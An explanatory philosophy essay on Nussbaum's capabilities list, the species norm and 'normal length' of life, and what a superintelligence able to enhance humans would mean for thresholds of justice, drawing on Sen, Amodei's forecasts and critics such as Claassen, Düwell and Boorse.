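# Species-norm capability lists and human enhancement under superintelligence

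## The capabilities approach and why superintelligence raises the enhancement question

The capabilities approach is a framework in political philosophy and development economics for judging how well people live by what they are actually able to do and be, rather than by their income or how satisfied they feel. The Indian economist Amartya Sen developed it in the 1980s, and the United Nations bases its Human Development Index on it. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later turned it into a theory of minimum justice, with a list of ten "central capabilities" that a society owes to each of its members.

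Nussbaum had in mind people who have too little because of poverty, disability or discrimination. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field, might help bring everyone up to a decent level on all ten capabilities and then be able to extend lifespans or memory beyond what any human has ever had. Anyone who wants to use Nussbaum's list as a standard for what people should get from such a system has to say what, if anything, they should get beyond that decent level.

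### Capability and functioning

A functioning is something that a person actually does or is, such as eating well or taking part in a strike. A capability is the real opportunity to do or be that thing. The usual example compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. Their functioning is the same, since neither eats, but only the person who fasts has the capability to eat. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use this example to show that measuring outcomes alone gives a misleading picture of someone's life.

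A capability is a real opportunity, which distinguishes it from a formal right or a resource. Sen calls the conditions that let a person turn a means into an opportunity "conversion factors". *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether AI models can connect abstract human rights to people's lives, follows Sen in dividing these factors into personal ones such as health and literacy, social ones such as law and custom, and environmental ones such as distance and infrastructure. A bicycle greatly expands what someone can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but does very little for someone in a desert.

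Nussbaum (2008), in *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*, an essay for the US President's Council on Bioethics, distinguishes three kinds of capability. Basic capabilities are a person's untrained capacities, and internal capabilities are the trained ones. Combined capabilities are trained capacities together with circumstances that allow the person to use them. An educated person under a regime that suppresses free speech has the internal capability to speak out but not the combined one. Nussbaum argues that politics should aim at combined capabilities. This distinction matters for enhancement because an AI system could enlarge a combined capability by changing either the person or the person's surroundings, and only changing the person is enhancement in the usual sense.

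### Sen's open version and Nussbaum's list

Sen has never fixed a list of capabilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* entry, he holds that no list is complete, because people should always be able to revise it. Nussbaum criticises him for this, for not rejecting cultural relativism outright, and for not grounding the theory in truly human functioning, an idea she takes from Aristotle and Marx. In 1995 she treated her own list as static, but she has since accepted that it could change.

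The disagreement between Sen and Nussbaum matters once human capacities can grow without any known limit. Sen's framework can be used to compare societies by how much real freedom their members have, and a society whose members could live to 150 would presumably rank higher. But the comparison does not establish who has been wronged by not getting such a life. Nussbaum's version is a theory of entitlement, so it specifies what people can claim. To do that, she needs a definite list of capabilities and, for each, a level at which society has done its duty.

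These are the ten items, shortened from the appendix to the 2008 essay:

1. **Life:** living to the end of a human life of normal length.
2. **Bodily health:** good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity:** freedom of movement, security against assault, sexual satisfaction and choice in reproduction.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** using the mind in a "truly human" way, with an adequate education and freedom of expression and worship.
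5. **Emotions:** loving, grieving, and feeling longing, gratitude and justified anger.
6. **Practical reason:** forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on the plan of one's life.
7. **Affiliation:** living with and toward others, and having the social bases of self-respect as a person of equal worth.
8. **Other species:** living with concern for animals, plants and the world of nature.
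9. **Play:** laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. **Control over one's environment:** taking part in political choices, and holding property and seeking work on an equal basis with others.

Every item on Nussbaum's list is an ability, and she words most of them without saying how much is enough. Where she does give a measure, it is usually loose ("adequate") or a comparison with other citizens ("on an equal basis"). The exception is the first item, a life of "normal length", which is close to a number that medicine could change.

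### The threshold, and why the goal is capability

In Nussbaum's theory, the threshold is the level of a central capability below which a life falls short of human dignity. A society that leaves any citizen below the threshold on any of the ten capabilities is not minimally just. A surplus in one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another, so a generous health service does not excuse a government that denies people the vote.

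Nussbaum claims much less about life above the threshold. She deliberately keeps the list short and describes it as a set of prerequisites for a life with dignity, so that religions and philosophies can each add their own account of what makes a life go well. The height of the threshold is also uncertain. Formosa and Mackenzie, in *Nussbaum, Kant, and the Capabilities Approach to Dignity*, describe it as an "ample" one, which puts it above bare survival, while Ratti and Graves remark in passing that "it is not clear what this threshold is".

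The vagueness of Nussbaum's threshold did little harm in the cases she considered. In 2008 she wrote about countries where life expectancy at birth was under 40, and about a district in West Bengal where women were dying in childbirth from anemia, unsafe water and distance from a clinic. These conditions fall below any plausible threshold. But a vague threshold is much less useful for deciding whether a healthy person who will die at 90 falls below it in a world where others reach 150.

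Nussbaum holds that society must secure the capability and leave the functioning to the person. A member of the Old Order Amish will not vote, but can accept that every citizen should have the right to. An atheist can likewise value religious liberty without practising a religion. She gives two reasons for this position. First, practical reason is on the list and shapes all the other items, so a person who is well fed or healthy without any say in the matter has not received what dignity requires. Second, people with very different beliefs can agree on a set of opportunities, whereas a duty to use them all would violate some of those beliefs. She therefore hopes for an overlapping consensus, the philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement on political principles among people who each accept them for their own reasons.

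For health, this means that a government should provide insurance, clinics, parks and accurate information, but should not penalise people who prefer to live unhealthily. The philosopher Richard Arneson has objected that health should be an exception, with actual healthy functioning as the goal. Nussbaum rejects this as disrespectful of people's choices, though she allows other exceptions. Children must go to school, because adult capabilities depend on it, and a government may not offer citizens the option of public humiliation, even to those who would accept it for money.

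If a superintelligence made everyone healthy, clever and cheerful without asking them, it would fail Nussbaum's standard, however good the results. The requirement to ask applies to ordinary medicine as much as to enhancement.

### What counts as enhancement, and what it can do in late 2026

The standard definition of enhancement in the literature covers biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Human Enhancement*, 2015, revised November 2025). This is narrower than everyday usage, in which any improvement is an enhancement. Under the standard definition, whether a technology is an enhancement depends on how it is used. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races.

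The definition depends on an idea of health, often defined as species-typical functioning, or what people of a given age and sex can normally do. Treatment brings a patient back into that range, and enhancement goes beyond it. Preventive medicine can also go beyond it. A vaccine can raise the body's resistance above its normal level, yet hardly anyone thinks a doctor oversteps the proper limits of medicine by giving one. The line between treatment and enhancement is clear enough for most purposes, but it does not by itself settle which interventions are suspect.

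Enhancements can also be moderate or radical. Moderate enhancement keeps a capacity within or close to what is now possible for human beings, while radical enhancement takes it far beyond that. A drug that gave an average student the memory of the best student in the class would be a moderate enhancement, and one that let people recall every page they had ever read would be a radical one. This distinction compares the result with the whole human range, whereas the previous distinction compares it with health.

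By these definitions, the technology of late 2026 is mostly treatment, with some moderate enhancement. Brain implants are the most striking case. In late November, Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved LINK, which the company describes as the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). More than 30 people have taken part in the company's work. The device reads neural activity through fine threads in the brain so that people with paralysis can control a computer, and one participant with the nerve disease ALS types with it. The implant is still investigational, and the approval covers only the trial, not its sale. It currently gives its users a substitute for abilities that most people already have, but *The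 Merge*, Vance's profile of the first recipient, reports that Musk sees a future in which humans and machines become one.

Embryo selection is more limited in principle. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can choose among genetically tested embryos, but every embryo draws on the same two genomes, so the choice cannot add a gene variant that neither parent carries. Athletes take drugs for strength and endurance, and healthy people take others in the hope of better memory, mood or concentration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry predicts that regulators will approve general cognitive enhancers only for patients with neurological disease, and that healthy people will then use them off-label. Enhancements also tend to improve one trait at a time and to have drawbacks, such as a longer life with more years of frailty. None of these methods has given a healthy person a capacity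 far beyond the human range.

### What a superintelligence would add

A well-known forecast of what AI could do to human biology comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would run as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, and each copy could carry out tasks lasting days or weeks. This is close to the usual idea of superintelligence.

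Amodei bases the forecast on an estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are usually tools for measuring or altering living systems, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Small groups of unusually able people make them, often years after they first became possible, which suggests that talent is the bottleneck. More intelligence should then speed up progress at least tenfold, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments must be done in sequence.

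Most of the predicted results are treatments, including the prevention or cure of nearly all infectious disease and most cancer. The two enhancements are "biological freedom", in which people fully control their weight, appearance and reproduction, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. To support the lifespan prediction, Amodei notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and that some turtles live 200 years.

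The first of these points is weaker than it looks, because life expectancy rose in the twentieth century mainly through fewer early deaths, especially among children. More people lived a life of normal length, which is the first item on Nussbaum's list. Doubling life expectancy again would require extending the normal length itself. Amodei grants that this would take quite different interventions, and says that his list of predictions follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. As the chief executive of an AI company, he also has an interest in the subject. Still, even if people don't live to 150, a reliable extra 30 years would be enough to make it unclear what length of life counts as "normal".

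In October 2024 Amodei thought that such a system could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. In late 2026, some forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human experts in every field within a few years, while others think this will take well over a decade. If the shorter forecasts are right, the means of radical enhancement could arrive while many people are still far below the threshold on several capabilities, and enhancement would then compete for money and attention with bringing everyone up to the threshold. If the longer forecasts are right, there is at least a chance of bringing everyone up to the threshold first.

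A superintelligence would also differ from a new drug in two ways. It could work on many capacities at once, raising the enhancement question for most of the list together instead of one trait at a time. And a few companies or governments might control it, which would give them more influence over what people can become than any doctor or drug company has had.

### Recent work on capabilities and AI

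Philosophers and AI researchers have begun to apply capabilities and related standards to AI, though with present systems in mind. Ratti and Graves propose that AI ethics should study how AI tools affect Nussbaum's central capabilities. They ask which conversion factors a tool's designers assume users have. Their leading example is a health-risk algorithm in the United States that used past spending on care as a proxy for medical need. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because spending reflects need only among people who can get care.

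Ratti and Graves consider an AI tool ethically controversial when it negatively affects capabilities. They say everyone should have an acceptable level of all ten capabilities, but don't specify that level. The closest they come is an example in which the designers of a meal programme for people with diabetes might set a threshold of one nutritious meal a day to make planning easier. A tool that doubled the memory of everyone who could pay for it would not be controversial by their standard unless it also reduced what somebody else could do.

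Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that work on AI safety has concentrated on preventing harm and needs a companion programme in which AI actively supports human flourishing. They criticise present safety work as a "floor without ceiling". The floor here is a minimum standard for the behaviour of AI systems, not a minimum level of human capability.

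Laukkonen and colleagues are pluralists about flourishing. They think users and communities should decide which goals a system pursues for them, and they warn repeatedly against paternalism. They leave open who has the standing to define flourishing and when an AI system may resist what a user says they want. They mention with approval that positive psychology studies ways of raising wellbeing and virtue beyond normal levels, but they set no level that an AI system should secure for anyone and say almost nothing about how much people can claim.

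### Three questions

People who ask how a superintelligence should apply Nussbaum's list tend to consider three options: bringing everyone to the species-typical level and stopping there, offering capabilities beyond that level, or leaving the matter to each person. These options need not conflict, because they address different questions. The first is about what a society with such a system owes its members, the second is about what it may offer them, and the third is about who decides whether a person takes up the offer.

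Since the questions differ, one person can accept all three answers, and Nussbaum comes close to doing so on lifespan. The first item on her list entitles people to a life of normal length. In the same essay, she calls prolonging life "a very good thing" that deserves encouragement, though she condemns those who pursue it for a privileged few while ignoring people who die young. She adds that a mentally fit person, free from undue pressure, may choose when to stop. Her views on what people are entitled to, what may be offered beyond that, and who decides are consistent with one another.

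The answers can still affect one another. If most people accepted the offer of a longer life, the meaning of "normal length" might change, and the entitlement with it. The answers conflict directly when someone treats the species-typical level as the most anyone may have, as well as the least everyone must get. Such a maximum limits what society may offer, and it needs its own argument. The fact that a society owes each person a life of normal length does not establish whether it should sell a longer one, give it away or forbid it.

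## How "truly human functioning" selects what goes on the list

Nussbaum's list has ten items, but people can do many other things, such as memorise railway timetables, hold grudges and humiliate one another. She uses the idea of truly human functioning to separate the abilities that give people a claim on society from the rest. Anyone applying her approach would have to use the same idea to decide whether an ability that nobody has yet could ever join the list.

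Nussbaum defended the idea most directly in a 1992 essay, *Human Functioning and Social Justice*, and has revised it since. In *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, Katzer (2010) finds three methods of selection in her work. One is to collect the ways people of many cultures have understood themselves. Another is to ask what a life must contain for people to recognise it as human. In the third, people with different views of life look for a list they can all accept. Katzer thinks the methods can coexist but point in different directions. Some of the sharpest objections to the list arise where the methods diverge.

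### Human nature from the inside

Essentialism about human beings is the view that all humans share certain essential properties, whatever their culture. Nussbaum accepts only a form she calls internalist, which starts from people's own judgments about which parts of their lives matter so much that a life without them would hardly be human. Metaphysical (or "externalist") essentialists instead look for facts about human beings that hold whatever people believe about themselves, such as facts a biologist might discover.

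Nussbaum thinks Aristotle was an internalist too. *The Foundations of Capability Theory* (Claassen and Düwell 2012) contrasts her reading with that of the philosophers Bernard Williams and Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought Aristotle based his ethics on a metaphysical biology. On her reading, he looked at what most people and the wise believed and asked whether anyone could seriously give those beliefs up. The moral philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse calls this conception of human nature "internal and evaluative" and doesn't think that makes it any worse (quoted in Kallhoff 2017, *Realistischer Humanismus*).

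Science therefore cannot determine what goes on the list. Nussbaum, in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), calls her approach "evaluative and ethical from the start". Knowledge of human nature shows what people can do and what difficulties they face, but not what is worth valuing. So even a superintelligence with complete knowledge of human biology would need to understand how people judge their own lives to know which ten capabilities to secure.

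### From stories to a list

In her early essays, Nussbaum draws largely on myths, many of them Greek, that place human beings between the beasts and the gods. The gods never die, and Aristotle argues that virtues such as justice and moderation do not apply to them. Beasts have neither reason nor language. Mythical creatures that do think and speak lack something else. The Cyclopes, for example, can talk but ignore the custom of hosting strangers. A story's age or fame proves nothing, so readers have to reflect on it and decide whether they accept its picture of what a human being is.

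Nussbaum asks two questions, which Katzer takes from a later book of hers. Which changes could a being go through and still be human, and what must a life contain for people to recognise it as human? She answers with imagined creatures, several of which Claassen and Düwell collect. People would not regard beings who looked like them as human if those beings lived forever, or if they put no value on their lives and wanted to die as soon as possible, so life goes on the list. Relations with other species go on the list because people would not recognise a creature that treated animals exactly like stones as human. Play goes on because a whole society unable to laugh would seem strange and frightening.

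Nussbaum offers what she calls a self-validating argument to people who disagree. Someone might hold, for example, that the best human life is entirely solitary. Aristotle's answer was that nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good. The defender of solitude can try to show that the common idea of humanity has room for solitary beings, or that other beliefs give people reason to revise it. If she fails, she can give in, or she can declare that her idea of what she is differs from everyone else's and live accordingly. Nussbaum expects her to avoid this last course because it means abandoning beliefs by which she defines herself. She is also already behaving like a social being when she argues with other people about the good life. The argument shows what she would have to give up to keep her position, but it doesn't refute it.

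With these features in hand, the 1992 essay distinguishes two thresholds. Below the lower one, a life is so impoverished that people would not call it human at all. Below the higher one they still recognise a human life but not a good one, because the person can do the characteristic human things only in a much reduced way. Politics should aim at the higher threshold. (How a society fixes that level, and how it applies to people with severe disabilities, are separate matters.)

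Having two thresholds deals with the objection that many people lack something on the list yet are plainly human. Katzer mentions the labour slave in ancient Rome, who had no political control. The slave is above the lower threshold and far below the higher one.

In later work Nussbaum describes the higher standard as a life worthy of human dignity. Claassen and Düwell object that she has never derived the list afresh from dignity, and that it still seems to rest on her earlier derivation from human nature. According to Formosa and Mackenzie, she regards dignity and the capabilities as intertwined, so that the ten capabilities are ways of realising a life with dignity. She admits that dignity is vague and takes its content from related ideas such as respect. Even so, judging by dignity instead of satisfaction can change what people are entitled to. Many people with severe cognitive disabilities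 might be content without schooling, but they would still have a claim to it on grounds of dignity, because a school that leaves a child's powers of mind undeveloped fails to respect the child.

### What passes and what fails

Play is a useful test case because it looks like a luxury. Nussbaum defends it by pointing to the "double day" of women who do a paid job and then come home to all the housework and care. Their lack of leisure gets in the way of much else on the list, including friendship, health and political life. She also argues that play and the free use of the imagination are part of a worthwhile life, not just a means to one. She says anyone who wants to put an item on the list has to make this sort of case.

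The capacity for cruelty may well be innate, but it does not belong on the list. Nussbaum recalls Adam Smith's remark that people deprived of education are "mutilated and deformed" in an essential part of their nature, and asks her readers to imagine a child whose upbringing has starved the capacity for cruelty instead. Nobody would call that child mutilated. In the 2008 essay, Nussbaum explains that a life worthy of human dignity does not need cruelty, so nobody has a claim on others to help develop it.

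Nussbaum's other example of an ability left off the list is whistling *Yankee Doodle Dandy* while standing on one's head. It isn't bad, and it probably has some basis in human nature, but it isn't very important.

So a capacity can stay off the list because it is bad or because it is minor. A society has reason to discourage cruelty, but no reason to discourage whistling upside down. Most capacities that enhancement might create would at first be left off as minor, like the whistling. The test is whether a life without the capacity falls short of dignity, and no life now falls short because the person can't remember every page they have read. That is not an argument against having such a memory. Nussbaum leaves freedoms that are not central to the ordinary political process, where people could vote to pay for them, regulate them or do nothing.

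The list can also grow. For centuries hardly anyone understood that a woman's right to refuse her husband sex was a crucial part of bodily integrity. Nussbaum thinks that to settle a case like this, people have to show how the disputed liberty affects other entitlements, because a vague appeal to dignity is not enough. For example, they could show how safety at home affects women's health and their equality as citizens and workers. She thinks some cases, such as plural marriage and homeschooling, remain unclear.

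### Practical reason and affiliation

Nussbaum calls practical reason (planning one's own life) and affiliation (living with others as their equal) "architectonic", meaning that these two capabilities organise and pervade the other eight on the list. *The Role of Emotions in the Capabilities Approach* (2024) traces the idea to Aristotle, who saw rationality and sociability as the essential human functions. A person eats or works in a "truly human" way when they do so as a being who reasons and lives with others.

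Nussbaum argues that a policy falls short of dignity if it feeds people well but gives them no say, if it creates jobs but ignores relations between workers, or if it provides health care but ignores people's need for privacy. Practical reason organises the other capabilities because planning a life means choosing among them and ordering them. Affiliation also organises them, because people make public policy together, through families, friendships and political groups.

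This helps readers use the list to judge interventions it never mentions. Suppose a treatment gave people perfect health but left them unable to reconsider their plans. It would improve one capability, but by Nussbaum's standard it would damage all ten, because the patients could no longer exercise any of them in a truly human way.

### The Humorless Warrior

Claassen and Düwell doubt that the idea of a human life, or of a dignified one, can determine which capabilities belong on the list. They imagine a Humorless Warrior, who never laughs and prefers to settle conflicts by force. Both traits are recognisably human, yet the list includes the capability to laugh and not the capability to fight. They argue that if being human is the criterion, aggression and cruelty also qualify. If Nussbaum excludes them on ethical grounds, she is relying on another criterion that she has not stated. Green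 (2008) makes a similar point in his course notes, *Aristotelian Essentialism Notes for October 28*. Nussbaum cannot exclude cruelty because it is unethical, since her argument was supposed to establish what is ethical.

The Warrior also objects to humour. He finds it worthless, but he pays taxes to a state that treats it as a basic good and would have trained him in it as a child. Claassen and Düwell conclude that Nussbaum conflates three judgments: that a feature is human, that it deserves moral protection, and that the state should protect it.

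Nussbaum's best reply to the objection about aggression is that her use of "human" was always partly evaluative. Facts about what people can do supply the candidates for her list, and an ethical judgment chooses among them. The objection would defeat a theory that claimed to derive ethics from anthropology, but she makes no such claim. However, her reply concedes that "truly human" names the ethical judgment without explaining it. Degerman's (2014) explanation, in *Essentialist capabilities versus humorless warriors*, is that some capabilities are excluded because they conflict with the assumption that human beings are fundamentally social and reasonable. Practical reason and affiliation then serve as a filter. This filter works well for excluding cruelty to one's neighbours, but less well for excluding disciplined aggression against outsiders, which close-knit and calculating groups have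 often practised.

She can answer that the state owes people only the opportunity for humour, and that every state taxes its citizens for some things they don't want. This defends leisure better than humour, because the double day shows that people need free time but doesn't show that finding things funny is a matter of justice.

Claassen and Düwell would take practical reason off the list and use it to select the rest, keeping only the capabilities necessary to it. They follow the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts at all must accept certain rights. An agent regards her own goals as good, so she must also value whatever she needs to pursue any goal, which Gewirth sums up as freedom and well-being. She must want other people not to interfere with these, and so, he argues, must claim a right to them. Since her only ground for the claim is that she is an agent,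 she must grant the same right to every other agent. If Gewirth's argument works, its advantage over Nussbaum's is that anyone who denies its conclusion contradicts herself, while Nussbaum's hermit can keep rejecting her conclusion by accepting some loss. Philosophers have disputed every step, and Claassen and Düwell do not try to settle the dispute.

The resulting list would be shorter. Humour, sex and relations with other species would go, and affiliation would lose its special role. It would also be less tied to the species, since Gewirth's rights belong to agents, and people with greatly enhanced powers would keep them as long as they still acted for purposes. But this approach does not easily cover human beings who will never be agents in the required sense, and they are part of the reason Nussbaum refuses to rest dignity on rationality alone. The list would also leave out much of what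 people fear losing through enhancement, such as the capacity to grieve or play, which an agent might not need to pursue goals very efficiently.

### What a consensus adds

In her later work Nussbaum presents the list as a political agreement rather than a metaphysical truth about human nature. She argues in the 2008 essay that a state that builds its principles on one religion or philosophy makes room only for the consciences of those who accept it. Her model is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose framers had deep religious differences but could agree that a human being is an end and not merely a means. Each tradition could then explain this in its own way, with or without a soul. A short list makes such agreement easier because people of every reasonable outlook have to accept each item. Since the absence of any item counts as an injustice, a long list would also bring more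 cases in which a society cannot meet one claim without violating another.

Claassen and Düwell think a consensus is the wrong tool for justifying the list. Rawls used it to show how a just society could be stable, and he limited it to constitutional democracies, whereas Nussbaum wants a list that is correct and applies worldwide. They also doubt that a consensus, which is public, fits with her other main method, reflective equilibrium, in which a theorist adjusts their own principles and intuitions against each other until they agree.

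The two methods can be reconciled if they serve different purposes. Nussbaum writes that the quality of the argument, not the number of supporters, matters in deciding what is central. On that view, an item belongs on the list because of the argument for it, and the prospect of consensus shows that a state may act on it without disrespecting citizens who see life differently.

Katzer argues that only one of the three methods, the consensus, can produce the liberal items on the list, which cover individual liberty, non-discrimination and democracy. The study of how people have understood themselves cannot, because most of the world's literature comes from unequal societies. The Roman parable of Menenius Agrippa served to justify social inequality, and readers of Nietzsche may conclude that a good life requires power over others. Nussbaum could set such works aside, but she would then need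 some other principle for choosing the books. Asking what makes a life recognisably human cannot produce the liberal items either, since people living under dictatorships remain human. The consensus can produce them only because Nussbaum asks the participants to begin from human dignity, which in its modern sense already includes the equal status of all human beings. The procedure therefore assumes equality rather than establishing it.

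Nussbaum can grant this. She says that equality holds "a primitive place" in the theory, to be confirmed by how well it fits with the rest. Katzer sees nothing wrong with presupposing equality, and objects only to the idea that reflection on the good life supplies it. But equality implies only that people have the same basic claims. Reflection on human life has to show whether those are claims to schooling, votes or leisure. Likewise, equality implies that if anyone has a basic claim to live to 150, everyone does, but whether anyone has such a claim depends on what a human life needs.

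### Who does the judging

Nussbaum phrases her test as a question about what *we* believe must be there. She is confident that the answers will converge, partly because she believes people share what she calls grounding experiences. They all feel pain, have bodily needs, depend on others and know that they will die.

Even the feelings that draw people to the list depend on this common ground. Nussbaum relies on compassion to motivate people to help those who fall below the threshold. But in her theory of emotions, compassion includes a judgment that someone has lost something serious, which people make according to their own idea of a flourishing life. Someone who feels compassion for a person with no time to play must already think that play matters. *The Role of Emotions in the Capabilities Approach* concludes that her argument begs the question. This circularity does limited harm among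 people with similar lives, because they can usually find some loss that they all take seriously and argue from there.

The procedure has less force where lives differ more. As a last resort, the hermit could announce that her idea of herself was not the common one, and Nussbaum relied on what she would lose by doing so to deter her. Claassen and Düwell point out that the Humorless Warrior could already accept that loss without much trouble. For a person who no longer aged, or no longer needed company, the loss might be close to nothing, and the self-validating argument would then give that person no reason to accept the list.

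## How the species norm sets levels and decides who is covered

Nussbaum arrived at ten capabilities by asking what a human life must contain, but this left open how much of each a person can claim and which beings can claim anything. She relies on the species norm, the form of life characteristic of a creature's species, to answer both questions. She develops the idea in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), a book about three groups that she thinks social contract theories neglect: people with disabilities, people in poor countries, and animals. Those theories treat justice as terms that roughly equal parties would agree on for mutual advantage, so they struggle to explain what society owes to anyone who has little to offer in return.

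### Who has dignity

In the 1990s Nussbaum's own theory also excluded some people, because she held that a being with two human parents was not human if it lacked the capacities without which a life is too impoverished to count as human. The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan objected in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996) that the capacities she named, such as thinking about the future and taking part in ethical conversation, belong to persons in general, so Martians might have them, while some human beings do not.

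Nussbaum later based dignity on "basic capabilities", the undeveloped powers a person is born with. This was also risky, because people had so often wrongly denied that women, racial minorities and people with disabilities had these powers. Her practical advice was to proceed as if everyone had all of them. In the 2008 essay she went further and stopped requiring any particular power. Full and equal dignity now belongs to any child of human parents who has at least one of an open-ended set of capacities for major human activities. Someone who can love and care for others but cannot read qualifies, and so does someone who reads well but finds other people baffling. She excludes only human beings in whom she sees no striving at all, such as someone in a persistent vegetative state or a baby born with anencephaly, in which most of the brain never forms.

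The political goal is much stricter than the basis of dignity, which any of several abilities can satisfy. Every citizen has a claim to all ten capabilities, at the same threshold. Nussbaum gives two reasons for not lowering this goal for people who will find it hard to reach. Giving one citizen the vote and property rights while denying them to another would violate equal respect. And a society that set lower targets for some people would lose a strong incentive to develop their abilities as far as possible.

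Under this structure, enhancement cannot give anyone extra dignity. A woman with a greatly enlarged memory has the same standing as her unenhanced brother, because one capacity is enough for full standing. She would also keep that standing however she changed, as long as she retained some human capacity for activity, because she would still be the child of human parents.

The first human being had no human parents and so, by Nussbaum's test, no claim to a dignified life, as Cano Rodríguez (2024) points out in *Building, disassembling, and reconstructing humans' entitlement to a dignified life*. Cano Rodríguez would replace parentage with genetic information that only members of the species have. This would cover the first human, but it would also make coverage depend on genes, which genetic enhancement alters. Nussbaum's test still covers an edited embryo, which, unlike the first human, is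 a case that a government might have to decide.

### Chimpanzees, language and guardians

Utilitarian philosophers often compare a child who has a profound intellectual disability with a chimpanzee of similar abilities, and suggest that people owe both the same. Nussbaum thinks this comparison ignores where the child will live. The child can't go and live among chimpanzees. Her parents and carers are human, as are any friends, sexual partners or children she may have, so she needs what people need to live among human beings.

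For example, many chimpanzees can learn some language, but in a chimpanzee community it is what Nussbaum calls a "frill", so people have no duty to pay for lessons, though they may have other duties to chimpanzees. For a human child, language is central to almost everything, and society should make every effort to teach it. The argument depends on the value of an ability within a way of life, so it would hold even if the child and the chimpanzee found language equally hard to learn.

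Some people will not reach every item on the list, whatever society does. Nussbaum says they still have those capabilities but exercise them through a guardian. Guardianship should cover as few areas of life as possible, and the guardian should help the person decide instead of deciding for her. If a young woman cannot choose a candidate, her guardian votes as she would probably want, and still votes on her behalf if nobody can tell what that is.

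In *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, David Wasserman and McMahan accept that such help serves many people well, but argue that it fails for those who have no self-awareness and cannot act on reasons. A vote expresses a judgment, so a guardian can vote in such a person's interests but cannot carry out a decision she never made. The right to vote also includes the right to vote badly, which no responsible guardian could use on her behalf. They add that a 12-year-old has far greater powers and gets no surrogate vote, yet few people consider this an insult to the child's dignity. Surrogate jury service is even harder to defend. Nussbaum concedes that the verdict would reflect the guardian's own judgment, and that the point is to keep the person's name in the pool.

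Relying on guardians also fits awkwardly with disability studies, which, according to *Equality, Freedom, and/or Justice for All* (2009), tends to emphasise people representing themselves.

Wasserman and McMahan are right that the guardian's vote isn't the woman's own. If a capability is a real opportunity to do something, she does not have the capability to vote. Nussbaum's concern that politicians will ignore people who cast no votes is still a good reason to have someone vote in their interests. But the list is then the same for everyone only in the sense that society owes each person something under every heading, either the ability itself or a substitute.

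### Boorse's statistical norm

People who talk about a norm for the species often mean a statistical one. The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Christopher Boorse, in a 1977 paper called *Health as a Theoretical Concept*. Boorse starts with a reference class of organisms that share a functional design, which for human beings means people of one sex and one age group. The normal function of a part of the body is the contribution that it typically makes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency, meaning efficiency within or above a chosen central range of the population. A disease is an internal state that reduces some ability below that range. (Boorse added a clause for limits that the environment imposes on everybody.)

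Boorse intended this as a description, free of value judgments. Nussbaum's norm is a judgment about which parts of a species' way of life matter, and the two can classify the same person differently. A man who never finds anything funny may be healthy by Boorse's definition if his heart, liver and fertility are normal, but he may fall short on Nussbaum's capability of play. A woman with a slightly weak sense of smell is below typical efficiency, but nobody would say that her life lacks dignity. When the two accounts lead to the same conclusion, as they do about untreated blindness, they do so for different reasons.

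Boorse's and Nussbaum's norms also respond differently when the population changes. Boorse compares 85-year-olds with each other, so a heart typical for that age counts as healthy. If most 85-year-olds took a drug that gave them the heart of a 40-year-old, those who had not taken it would eventually count as diseased, even though their bodies had not changed. For Nussbaum, such a change would be a reason to reconsider what a dignified life needs, and the answer might stay the same.

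"At least typical" also means that Boorse's definition has no upper limit, so a person with superb eyesight counts as healthy. McMahan (2009) observes in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that many people see a moral reason to raise the future abilities of an impaired fetus to the normal level, but none to raise them further. Boorse's definition sets the normal level but does not make it a limit on what society owes. The political philosopher Norman Daniels did so in a theory of just health care.

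### A life of normal length

The first item on the list shows most clearly what the species norm does, because it concerns a quantity. Nussbaum gives three figures for life expectancy at birth: about 35 years in ancient Greece, under 40 in many poor countries when she was writing, and about 80 in rich ones. She expects many people in the poor countries think it natural to die early, just as they may think it natural to lose most of their children before the age of five. But the low figures result from poverty, bad sanitation and the unequal distribution of medical care, and in Greece also from constant war.

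Life expectancy at birth is an average, so it can mislead about how long people normally live. If half of a population died at 2 and the other half at 70, life expectancy would be 36, though nobody died near that age. The normal length of a life in that society is arguably 70, but half its people don't get the chance to reach it. Most of the rise in life expectancy from 35 to 80 came from giving more people that chance, whereas extending healthy life to 150 years would lengthen the normal life.

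"Normal length" has at least four possible readings. They differ about the past as well as the future:

| Reading of "normal length" | Did a Greek who died at 35 fall short? | What people can claim once medicine offers 150 healthy years |
|---|---|---|
| The current average | No | More, but only as treated people become common |
| The best that any population has achieved | Yes, if another population had lived longer | 150, once some population has reached it |
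| A fixed number, say 80 | Yes | 80 |
| An ethical judgment about what a dignified life needs | Yes, because war and poverty cut the life short | 80 or more, depending on how people then live |

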